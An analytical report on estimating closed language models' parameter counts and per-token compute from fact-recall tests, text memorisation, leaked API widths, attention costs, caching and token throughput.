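*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) distinguishes skills from facts. Better training can fit the same reasoning ability into a smaller model, so ability is a poor guide to size. But general knowledge isn't enough to deduce the year a small museum opened, so a model that gives the right year must have stored it. If the year could be anything from 1500 to 2025, storing it takes about 9 bits. Earlier experiments that Li cites found that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

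This storage limit alone proves very little about a model's size, because the answers to Li's 1,400 test questions, at 9 bits each, would fit in about 6,300 parameters. The size estimate also depends on the assumption that models learn facts roughly in order of how often those facts appear in web text. If so, the rarest facts a model can recall indicate how much it has stored in total.

Li divided the 1,400 questions into seven levels of 200, using six models of increasing strength, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the level of the weakest model that answers it correctly, and none of the six can answer the questions in the seventh level. One question in the easiest level asks for the capital of Norway, one in the third asks for the year of the Battle of Hastings, and one in the hardest asks which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada).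 GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. Across all levels, 557 questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and another 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or colleague connected with their work.

In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, a correct answer earned one point, a refusal earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point. Li averaged the points within each level, averaged the seven levels, and fitted a line to the results of 89 open models:

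score = α × log₁₀(N) + β

Here N is the total number of parameters in billions. The slope, α, was 14.7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. For a closed model, Li took the measured score and solved for N:

N = 10^((score − β) / α)

The score is in the exponent, so a small difference in score makes a large difference in estimated size. One additional percentage point raises the estimate by 17 percent, and five additional points more than double it.

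Li checked the method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.59, and 88 percent of the predictions were within a factor of three. A few were far off, including estimates of seven times the actual size for a 70-billion-parameter NVIDIA model and 18 billion parameters for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

The first version's estimates for closed models included these:

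| Model | Estimated total parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 28.7 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 trillion | 1.8 to 15.6 trillion |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 trillion | 1.4 to 12.1 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 trillion | 0.58 to 5.1 trillion |
| GPT-4o | 720 billion | 241 billion to 2.1 trillion |
| GPT-4 | 666 billion | 223 billion to 2.0 trillion |

Only the two oldest models in this table have well-known estimates from other evidence, and those estimates match the table poorly. GPT-4's leaked size of 1.8 trillion parameters is near the top of its interval, and Erdil's estimate of 200 billion for GPT-4o is below the bottom of its interval. Erdil also put GPT-4o at about an eighth of GPT-4's size, while Li's figures make it slightly larger than GPT-4, so at least one of these methods is badly wrong about GPT-4o.

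Recall has one big advantage over general ability as a guide to size, because recall scores at a given size stay stable over time. Li compared 96 open models released between September 2023 and April 2026 and found no significant change in the recall scores of models of the same size. If models had become more efficient at storing facts as quickly as some researchers think they have at reasoning, these scores would have risen by about 1.2 points a month. On GPQA Diamond, the science test that proved misleading for choosing a stand-in, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month.

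### How GPT-5.5 shrank from 9.7 trillion to 1.5 trillion

Two outside researchers soon reran Li's code and found that it raised every negative score on a level to zero, although according to the paper scores could fall below zero. This raised small models' scores the most, because they guess wrongly on many hard questions, and so made the fitted line flatter. With a flatter line, the same difference in score corresponds to a larger difference in size. Allowing negative scores, with no other change, cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning from 8.8 trillion parameters to 1.9 trillion.

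They also flagged 131 questions, about 9 percent, as ambiguous or wrong. Many of these asked about a computer scientist who shares a name with another established researcher, so a model could lose a point for describing the other researcher. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion.

The corrected estimate of 1.5 trillion may still be wrong. The corrected line fits the open models less closely, and its interval extends a factor of 5.7 in each direction instead of 3. The correction improved the estimate for Kimi K2.5, which has about 1 trillion parameters, from 3.1 trillion to 680 billion, but slightly worsened the estimate for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, from 589 to 564 billion. The two researchers present their figure as evidence that the method is unstable and say they are quite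 uncertain about GPT-5.5's real size.

Li largely agreed. In a reply under the forum name bojieli gmail com, Li explained that AI agents had generated the paper, code and questions in about four days, with no outside review, and listed the results of other scoring choices. These are some of them, all on the original questions:

| Points for a wrong answer | Negative scores raised to zero | Models used for the line | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
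|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | makes no difference | all open models | 7.6 trillion | 1.7 trillion |
| 0 | makes no difference | mixture-of-experts only | 10.4 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| −1 | yes | all open models | 8.8 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
| −1 | no | all open models | 1.9 trillion | 1.9 trillion |
| −1 | no | mixture-of-experts only | 2.6 trillion | 2.5 trillion |

Even the estimated relative sizes vary between rows, with GPT-5.5 more than four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7 in the top row and the same size in the fourth. Li had picked the scoring rule that best fitted the open models, but that doesn't show which rule works for closed models several times larger. The reply concludes that, for now, the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

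Li then revised the paper. The new version does not penalize wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant, and it drops 89 defective questions. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, about half the original figure and three times the outside correction.

| | First version | Outside correction | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions used | 1,400 | 1,269 | 1,311 |
| Open models used | 89 | 89 | 93 |
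| Points for a wrong answer | −1, with floor | −1, no floor | 0 |
| 90% interval, each way | factor of 3.0 | factor of 5.7 | factor of 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.54 trillion |

The revised interval for GPT-5.5 is roughly 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters. It accounts for the scatter of the open models around the fitted line but not for the choice of scoring rule, so the real uncertainty is larger.

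Dropping the penalty removes an arbitrary choice, but it also makes a refusal count the same as not knowing the answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scores 51.1 percent in the revised test, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.6 percent. On the revised line, those scores correspond to about 50 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters, a difference of roughly a factor of 20. Li attributes most of this gap to refusals, since Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85 percent of the fifth-level questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined only 15 percent. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

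Penalizing wrong answers instead favours models that decline to guess. With a penalty of two points per wrong answer, the revised estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 rises from 0.54 to 1.5 trillion parameters, while the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost never declines, falls from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion. It's hard to see which scoring rule would be neutral.

The line is also least certain at the sizes of the largest closed models. The only models Li had with about 1 trillion parameters or more were Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, at about 1 trillion, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated size was about a tenth of its actual size. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, could now extend the line, but the revised estimate for GPT-5.5 would still be well above that size.

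Wrong answers can also help show whether two models have the same parameters. Independently trained models almost never invent the same wrong answer to an obscure question. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so on 56 percent of the rare-fact questions that both got wrong, which suggests that they have the same parameters. The figure was under 10 percent for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and zero out of 15 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. These counts are small, but they suggest that a size estimate for one version may not apply to the next.

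### Lower bounds from famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses texts that nearly every model has seen many times, rather than obscure facts. The test gives a model a short fragment of *Hamlet*, the Bible, *Alice in Wonderland* or one of 34 other well-known works and asks for the next word. Larger models tend to get more of these right. Scoring doesn't require judging whether an answer is partly correct or distinguishing between researchers with the same name.

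For each text, Nikolić drew 100 random fragments at each of six lengths, from 4 to 24 tokens, and prompted the model with each fragment in five wordings. Four obscure recent texts served as a baseline for how well the model predicts words it hasn't memorised. This gives 444 accuracy figures per model, one raw and one baseline-adjusted for each of 37 texts at each length.

Nikolić turns this list into a size in two ways:

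- **A fitted curve.** A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, compresses the 444 figures into the single number, z, that best separates the models. Across 19 dense open models, size in billions of parameters was about 41 × e^(0.62z).
- **A comparison of pairs.** A statistical test checks whether one model beats another consistently across the 37 texts. If a closed model beats an open one of known size, it is probably larger.

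The curve predicted every dense model's size to within a factor of two when Nikolić left that model out of the fit. In the comparison of pairs, about 90 percent of the "larger" verdicts were correct. The published lower bound is either half the curve's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the closed model beats, whichever is higher.

The bounds held for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models in the study, but most were loose. They ranged from 11 to 86 percent of the true total parameter count. One bound held only because the curve's estimate was halved. The curve gave 302 billion parameters for WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has 176 billion. The pattern in these 16 models does not guarantee that the bound will hold for another model.

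For closed models, the bounds are far below Li's estimates and don't conflict with them:

| Model | Nikolić's lower bound | Li's estimate, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 5.3 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 1.7 trillion |
| GPT-5.3 | 217 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.0 trillion |
| GPT-4o | 111 billion | 720 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 billion | 65 billion |

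GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all got a bound of 111 billion parameters because each beat Command A, an open Cohere model of that size, but did not clearly beat any larger model. Four open mixture-of-experts models got the same bound, though their actual sizes range from 397 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Nikolić therefore reads too much into the identical bounds by interpreting them as a sign that OpenAI has stopped making its models larger. The bound of 405 billion for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also depends on which models were in the comparison. The largest dense ones had 405 billion parameters, so the pairwise test could not have given a higher bound.

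### Hidden widths

In 2024, two research groups found a much more direct leak. Some commercial services returned enough numerical information about next-token probabilities to reveal a model's hidden width, the d in 24 × L × d². Carlini and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, confirmed widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, but didn't publish it. Finlayson and colleagues, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated it at about 4,096. OpenAI and Google changed their services after Carlini's group told them about the leak.

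GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, three times the width found for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so GPT-3.5 Turbo could not simply have been GPT-3 with extra training for conversation. This ruled out GPT-3 as a stand-in for estimating GPT-3.5 Turbo's compute. Keeping GPT-3's 96 layers and correcting only the width would have cut the estimate from 348 to 39 billion FLOPs per token.

But a width doesn't determine how many layers a model has, or how many experts. Three open models discussed earlier have a width of exactly 4,096:

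| Model | Layers | Total parameters | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8 billion | 16 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 284 billion | 26 billion |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 94 | 235 billion | 44 billion |

Finlayson and colleagues guessed that GPT-3.5 Turbo had about 7 billion parameters, which is typical of a dense model of its width. The two tests of recall give very different estimates, 17 billion from Nikolić's curve and about 245 billion from the score in Li's revised paper. Either estimate from recall is compatible with the width, since GPT-3.5 Turbo could be dense like Llama or have many experts like Qwen.

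For estimating compute, knowing a model's width would still be more useful than knowing its total parameter count. The three models in the table differ by a factor of 35 in total parameters but by a factor of less than three in FLOPs per token.

### From total parameters to FLOPs

A mixture-of-experts model stores facts in all its experts, including those it doesn't use for a given token, so its recall tracks its total parameter count more closely than its active parameter count. In the first version of Li's paper, total parameters explained 79 percent of the variation in scores among 37 open mixture-of-experts models, and active parameters explained 51 percent. In the revised version, which covers 41 models, the figures are 67 and 41 percent.

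The difference is probably smaller than those percentages suggest. According to a check of Li's first version, most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range makes any relationship look weaker. The typical error in predicted size was only about 13 percent larger for active parameters.

Nikolić's results show the same pattern more plainly. Six of the open models in that study have their total and active parameters in their names, so it's easy to compare both with the size the curve assigned from recall alone:

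| Model | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Size from recall (billions) | FLOPs per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 80 | 3 | 51 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 | 10 | 64 | 20 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 | 22 | 90 | 44 |
| ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B | 300 | 47 | 89 | 94 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-424B-A47B | 424 | 47 | 141 | 94 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 | 17 | 156 | 34 |

For all six models, the size estimated from recall is 30 to 64 percent of the total parameter count but 2 to 17 times the active count. Qwen3.5-397B has the highest estimate but ranks fourth in compute per token, needing only about a third as much as either ERNIE model.

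To get from a total to compute per token, an analyst has to supply the active share from somewhere else:

FLOPs per token = 2 × total parameters × active share

The outside correction gives GPT-5.5 1.5 trillion parameters. If 3 percent are active, which is at the low end for large open models, the model has 45 billion active parameters and uses 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token. Li's original estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters, with the 15 percent active share from the GPT-4 leak, gives 1.46 trillion active parameters and about 2.9 × 10¹² FLOPs per token, which is 32 times as many.

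| Total parameters | 3% active | 9% active | 15% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion (outside correction) | 90 billion FLOPs | 270 billion | 450 billion |
| 4.7 trillion (revised version) | 280 billion | 850 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| 9.7 trillion (first version) | 580 billion | 1.7 trillion | 2.9 trillion |

The disagreement over total size accounts for a factor of 6.5 and the active share for a factor of 5. The table leaves out the error around each size estimate. Using the bottom of the outside correction's interval and the top of the first version's would widen the range to between about 15 billion and 8.6 trillion FLOPs per token. Both extremes are unlikely, but the recall tests don't rule out either. OpenAI hasn't said that GPT-5.5 is a mixture-of-experts model. If it were dense, 1.5 trillion parameters would mean 3 trillion FLOPs per token, slightly more than the highest figure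 in the table.

Combining recall with prices and speeds, as Li suggests, could narrow the range for total size. It would narrow the range for the active share much less, because the speed of a busy service also depends mostly on total size, and input prices set only a loose upper limit on active parameters. For Claude Opus 4.5, that limit was 6.3 trillion, well above Li's first estimate of 3.4 trillion for the model's total size.

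## What does the formula leave out when prompts are long or work is reused?

The formula 24 × L × d² assigns the same compute to every token, regardless of position. In practice, later tokens take more compute because attention compares each token with the ones before it. Multiplying this figure by the number of billed tokens adds another error, because services bill for some tokens without processing them again and also process some tokens that they never deliver.

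### The attention term

For each earlier token, an attention head compares its query with that token's key, then adds the token's value to a weighted sum. Each of these two steps takes one multiplication and one addition per unit of head width. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) therefore counts 4 × n × head width FLOPs per head for a token with n tokens before it. In a standard layer the heads' widths add up to d, so the total across all L layers is 4 × L × n × d.

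In a prompt of n tokens, the first token has nothing before it and the last has nearly n, so the average attention compute per token is about half the last token's, or 2 × L × n × d. Kaplan and colleagues include this average in their forward-pass formula but drop it from their compute estimates, because most of their training texts were only 1,024 tokens long. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for writing code, reaches the same result by counting a comparison between every pair of positions and removing half, since no token attends to later ones.

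Setting each version equal to the main term shows where attention doubles the estimate:

- One token: 4 × L × n × d = 24 × L × d² when n = 6d
- Average over a prompt: 2 × L × n × d = 24 × L × d² when n = 12d

For GPT-3, 6d is about 74,000 tokens, 36 times the longest text the model could handle, so leaving the term out did little harm. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, which puts the two points at about 98,000 and 197,000 tokens. A prompt of 128,000 tokens is long enough for the term to matter a great deal:

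| Llama 3.1 405B, 128,000-token prompt | From parameters | From attention | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt token, on average | 810 billion FLOPs | 528 billion | 65% |
| Token generated at the end | 810 billion FLOPs | 1,057 billion | 130% |

Llama's grouped-query attention doesn't reduce these figures, because each query head still makes its own comparison. Erdil therefore multiplies the number of query heads by the width of each head, and an analyst should use that product for any model where it differs from d.

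Some published estimates include the attention term. Epoch AI guessed GPT-4o's depth and width and calculated that a short question with a 500-token reply uses about 0.3 watt-hours. A 10,000-token prompt raised this to 2.4 watt-hours and a 100,000-token prompt to almost 40, so a prompt 10 times as long used about 17 times the energy. If one part of the energy grows with prompt length and another with its square, these figures imply that attention accounts for about half the energy at 100,000 tokens. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI might already have been using a method that needed less compute than full attention.

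### Windows and running summaries

Attention compute grows with the square of the prompt length, so developers have good reason to reduce it. The simplest way is a *sliding window*, which lets a layer attend only to the most recent tokens. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* describes layers that alternate between a 128-token window and full attention. In the larger model, attention for a token generated after 128,000 others takes about 38 billion FLOPs in the 18 full layers and only 0.04 billion in the 18 windowed layers. The windows halve the attention compute, but the remainder is still almost four times the 10.3 billion FLOPs from the model's active parameters.

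*Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) finds the same halving in a simulation of a hypothetical gpt-oss-like model with 5 trillion parameters. Removing the windows raised the part of attention time that grows with context from 0.39 to 0.77 milliseconds per step.

*Linear attention* replaces the list of earlier keys and values with a running summary of fixed size, so the compute per token stays the same regardless of text length. The summary loses detail, and developers usually keep some full-attention layers as well. Kimi K3 has roughly three linear layers for each full-attention layer, so the part of its attention compute that grows with the text is about a quarter of what it would be with full attention in every layer. Other models combine linear layers with sliding windows, according to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention*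 (2026), so no layer's memory use grows with the text.

### Less memory, more arithmetic

DeepSeek-V3 uses *latent attention*, which saves memory but increases the compute needed for each comparison. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explains that each layer compresses the keys and values of all its heads into one vector of 512 numbers and caches it with an extra key of 64 numbers that carries the token's position. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives a cache of 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. About half of that sevenfold saving comes from having 61 layers instead of 126.

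The extra arithmetic comes when the model generates text. A standard head compares its query with a key of 128 numbers, but each of DeepSeek-V3's 128 heads works directly on the shared vector of 512 numbers, plus 64 for position. According to *NVFP4-MLA* (2026), latent attention takes 4.25 times as many FLOPs as grouped-query attention with the same number of query heads and 8 key-value heads, but stores about 3.6 times fewer numbers. Erdil's simpler count, which leaves out the position numbers, gives a factor of 4 for FLOPs.

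The FLOP count also depends on the order in which the software multiplies the matrices. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) describes a naive order that expands every short cached vector into full keys and values for each new token. With DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, this would take about 120 times as much arithmetic as working on the short vectors directly. Expanding makes sense when the model reads a prompt, because the model expands each vector once and reuses the result for all the later tokens. Attention then takes only about 1.25 times as many FLOPs as it would with standard heads.

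DeepSeek-V3's active parameter count understates its compute per token on long texts. After 128,000 tokens, each generated token needs about 2.2 trillion FLOPs for attention, 29 times the 74 billion for the model's active parameters. The total is higher than Llama 3.1 405B's 1.87 trillion at the same length, although Llama needs 11 times as many FLOPs per token on short texts.

### Attending to fewer things

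*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek then reduced this compute with *sparse attention*. A small component, the indexer, quickly scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. With V3's dimensions, the main attention levels off at about 35 billion FLOPs per generated token. The total still grows with context length, though much more slowly, because the indexer scores every earlier token. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that at long contexts the indexer accounts for a significant share of the attention compute.

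| Model | Attention | FLOPs from parameters | Attention FLOPs after 128,000 tokens | Length at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | full | 810 billion | 1,057 billion | 98,000 tokens |
| gpt-oss-120b | half the layers windowed | 10.3 billion | 38 billion | 35,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | latent | 74 billion | 2,175 billion | 4,400 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | latent and sparse | 74 billion | 35 billion plus the indexer | depends on the indexer |

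The rule n = 6d would put DeepSeek-V3's crossover at 43,000 tokens, which is ten times too high. Mixture-of-experts models generally reach the crossover at shorter context lengths because using few experts per token reduces parameter compute but not attention compute.

DeepSeek switched an existing model to sparse attention by training it further, without otherwise changing its architecture, and reports similar performance before and after. A closed model's long-prompt compute could likewise change between two versions of the same size.

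*DeepSeek-V4* goes further by merging the cached entries of neighboring tokens. Some layers merge every few entries into one and attend only to a selection of the merged entries. Others merge many more at a time and attend to all the results. A short window keeps the latest tokens uncompressed. At a context of one million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27 percent of V3.2's FLOPs per token, despite having more active parameters. DeepSeek counts these FLOPs in 8-bit equivalents, which give less weight to lower-precision arithmetic, so the ratio of plain operation counts may differ.

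Its successor breaks another assumption, that reading a token takes as much compute as generating one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model in which the upper 20 layers take their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20. Most prompt tokens can therefore skip most of the work in the upper half. The model activates 8 billion parameters for a prompt token and 16 billion for a generated one, which amounts to 16 and 32 billion FLOPs respectively. Its compute per generated token, again weighted by precision, rises by only a quarter between 4,000 and one million tokens of context.

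### Timing closed models

Outsiders can time OpenAI's and Anthropic's models even though they can't inspect the attention layers. In 2026, Epoch AI measured how long GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 took to return the first token of a reply. For long prompts, most of this time should be spent processing the prompt, and the speed of that processing depends mainly on how much arithmetic it takes. Computation with the parameters should add time proportional to the prompt's length, and full attention should add time proportional to the square of the length.

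The prompts contained between 50,000 and 900,000 tokens, mostly text from Project Gutenberg. Each began with the same cached passage of about 2,050 tokens, followed by a number unique to that request, which stopped the service from reusing anything after it. The shared opening made the timings less noisy, perhaps because it steered requests to the same machines. Epoch AI turned reasoning off, asked for a one-word answer, and shuffled the prompt lengths so that busy periods wouldn't distort the curve. It sent between 30 and 112 requests to each model and fitted this equation:

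seconds = α + β × x + γ × x²

Here x is the prompt length in millions of tokens. A γ of zero means a straight line. Epoch AI later added GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | α | β | γ | 95% interval for γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.65 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.48 | 20.5 | 11.6 | 8.6 to 16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 13.1 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 |
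| Claude Opus 5 | 1.80 | 20.4 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 |

The GPT curves clearly bend upward. For Terra, another 10,000 tokens add 0.07 seconds at a prompt length of 100,000 tokens and 0.22 seconds at one million. For Sonnet, they add 0.13 seconds at either length. Two other fitting methods, which treat slow responses as queueing delays, give the same shapes.

The evidence for Opus is much weaker than for Sonnet. Its timings were so noisy that the interval includes both zero and Terra's value of 8.0. That interval comes from a different fitting method than the point estimates. Epoch AI describes Opus as close to linear in the main text but calls the result inconclusive in an appendix.

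The companies' prices fit the timings. OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-5.6 requests with more than 272,000 input tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at every length. But companies can set prices for other reasons. A nearly straight line in the timings could come from linear attention, sliding windows, sparse attention with an indexer that uses little compute, or a service that assigns more chips to longer prompts, so it doesn't show which design a model uses.

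The slope also can't tell us FLOPs per token. Sonnet's β is more than twice Terra's, but Sonnet could be a larger model, or it could run on slower or fewer chips. Comparing β with γ is a little more informative, since the number of chips affects both. Terra's β and γ terms are equal at about 690,000 tokens. In FLOPs, the corresponding terms are equal at 197,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 405B and about 70,000 for gpt-oss-120b. So either Terra also restricts attention in many of its layers, or it has an unusually large number of active parameters relative to its attention. The comparison is rough, because chips may run the two kinds of arithmetic at different efficiencies and sending the prompt also takes time.

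Later measurements suggest that the compute used for attention can change quickly between model versions. From GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, γ fell by 59 percent. The newer model was a second slower at 50,000 tokens but 2.3 seconds faster at 850,000. An attention estimate fitted to one version could therefore be badly wrong for the next.

### Tokens billed and operations performed

Total compute depends on the number of tokens processed as well as the FLOPs per token. If the start of a prompt is already in a service's key-value cache, the service skips the forward passes for those tokens but still charges a reduced price for them. Some models have to repeat part of this work. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash doesn't keep its sliding-window entries in long-term storage, so it reprocesses the last window of tokens to rebuild them approximately. New tokens must also still attend to the cached ones.

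Counting only the visible text underestimates compute when a model hides its reasoning. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 and o3-mini models but reported how many tokens they used. On five questions, Epoch AI found that o1 averaged 1,392 tokens, o3-mini 1,374 and GPT-4o 540. If o1's visible answers were about as long as GPT-4o's, they made up less than half of its tokens.

In speculative decoding, the large model also does work on rejected draft tokens, which users are not billed for. Drafting four tokens at a time adds 16 to 58 percent to the large model's arithmetic at the acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 that Erdil measured in the Llama family. Longer drafts waste more work. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, drafting 16 tokens at a time would make the large model do 3.3 times as much arithmetic as it would without speculative decoding.

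Choosing the draft length well can reduce this waste. In *What Does a Token Cost?*, Du, Han and colleagues (2026) used a model with half a billion parameters to draft tokens for one with 72 billion. Matching the length of each draft to the stretch of text the small model could predict reduced the number of drafted tokens by 32.6 percent, compared with a fixed length of 16. But they told the system in advance where the small model would succeed, so the reduction would probably be smaller in a real service.

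Token counts aren't comparable between models because each tokenizer divides text differently. Kaplan and colleagues' training text averaged 0.71 words per token, and Epoch AI uses 0.75 for OpenAI's later models. A 96,000-word document would be about 136,000 tokens at the first rate and 128,000 at the second. Tokenizers can also change within one product line, as Anthropic's did between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Comparing two models' FLOPs per token without adjusting for this can make the one with shorter tokens seem to need less compute for a given text than it does.

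Finally, a model can run the same layers more than once. Kaplan and colleagues trained some models that do this, called Universal Transformers, to compare them with ordinary transformers. A model that sends each token through its whole stack of layers twice performs about four FLOPs per parameter instead of two. You couldn't detect this from its parameter count or from a test of how many facts it remembers.

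### One agent request

Software agents, which call a model repeatedly during a task, combine long prompts with heavy reuse. Suppose an agent sends 128,000 tokens of instructions, files and earlier steps to Llama 3.1 405B and receives 1,000 tokens back. If only the last 1,000 prompt tokens are new since the previous call, the service can reuse cached results for the other 127,000.

| FLOPs | Nothing cached | 127,000 tokens cached |
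|---|---|---|
| Reading: parameters | 1.04 × 10¹⁷ | 0.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Reading: attention | 6.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Generating: parameters | 0.8 × 10¹⁵ | 0.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Generating: attention | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Total | 1.73 × 10¹⁷ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |

Multiplying 129,000 tokens by 810 billion FLOPs per token gives 1.04 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs with or without the cache. This estimate is 40 percent too low without the cache and 28 times too high with it.

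Reuse lowers the price of the request much less than it lowers the compute. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 5's prices per million tokens as $0.50 for cached input, $6.25 for new input that the service also stores in the cache, and $25 for output. At those prices, the request would cost about $0.83 without reuse and $0.09 with it, a factor of about 9. Reuse cuts the FLOPs for Llama by a factor of 46, more than the 31-fold range from the choice of stand-in for GPT-4o.

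## How are the estimates used to track total compute, and do outside figures confirm them?

To get from one token to a company's total compute, an analyst needs to know how many tokens the company processes and what fraction of its chips' peak speed goes into useful arithmetic, known as *utilisation*:

Chips needed = (FLOPs per token × tokens per second) / (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Google is unusual in publishing token counts. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's models processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute (about 530 million a second) in the third quarter of 2026 through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call a model. That was up from 7 billion a minute a year earlier. Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) describes an earlier figure in this series, 16 billion tokens a minute, as "direct API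 use by our customers", so the series leaves out Search and the Gemini app. Those probably account for most of the traffic, since Epoch AI cites a Google figure from around the same time of 72 billion tokens a minute (1.2 billion a second) for all of the company's platforms.

Outsiders don't know which Gemini models handle the API traffic, so the table uses three open mixture-of-experts models as stand-ins. It gives the results in NVIDIA H100 chips, at 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. Google mostly runs its own chips, so the H100 is only a unit of measurement here.

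| Stand-in | FLOPs per token | H100s at 30% utilisation | H100s at 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26 billion | 23,000 | 69,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 64 billion | 57,000 | 171,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 208 billion | 185,000 | 555,000 |

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, with the choice of stand-in accounting for a factor of eight and utilisation for a factor of three. The lower utilisation rate, 10 percent, is Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for inference, and the higher rate, 30 percent, is roughly what its 2026 analysis of newer chips implies.

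Even the lowest figure could be too high, because the calculation assumes a full forward pass for every token. If Google counts cached input, many of the 32 billion tokens took almost no new computation. When Epoch AI prices coding agents, it assumes that 80 percent of their input comes from a cache. At that rate, a request with 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would need forward passes for only 6,000 tokens, which would cut the number of chips by a factor of about four.

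### How much text could the world's chips produce?

In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI ran the calculation in the other direction, from the number of chips to the number of tokens they could generate. It considered the 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s that NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025, which together made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. It assumed that all of them ran Kimi K2.6, which has the same total and active parameter counts as Kimi K2, and that each user received at least 35 tokens a second.

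It considered three types of request. The shortest is close to the average request on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. The middle one is as long as an average request from a coding agent, and the longest represents a long coding session. The last column below adds the input tokens to Epoch AI's results.

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per request | Output tokens per second, worldwide | Input and output tokens per second |
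|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

Output falls by a factor of 40 from the shortest requests to the longest, but total tokens processed fall by less than a factor of three. Most of the drop in output occurs because the model processes more input for each token it generates.

Like Erdil's speed formula, the calculation compares arithmetic time with memory time, here for a rack of 72 chips. For the shortest requests on GB200s, arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per request. Moving data takes about 869 milliseconds per batch plus half a millisecond per request. Most of the 869 milliseconds is spent reading the model's parameters once for each of the 1,000 output tokens. A rack can read the prompts of one batch while it generates replies for another, so only the longer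 of the two times limits its output. Memory time is longer until a batch reaches about 870 requests, after which arithmetic is the limit and FLOPs per token determine how much text the rack can produce.

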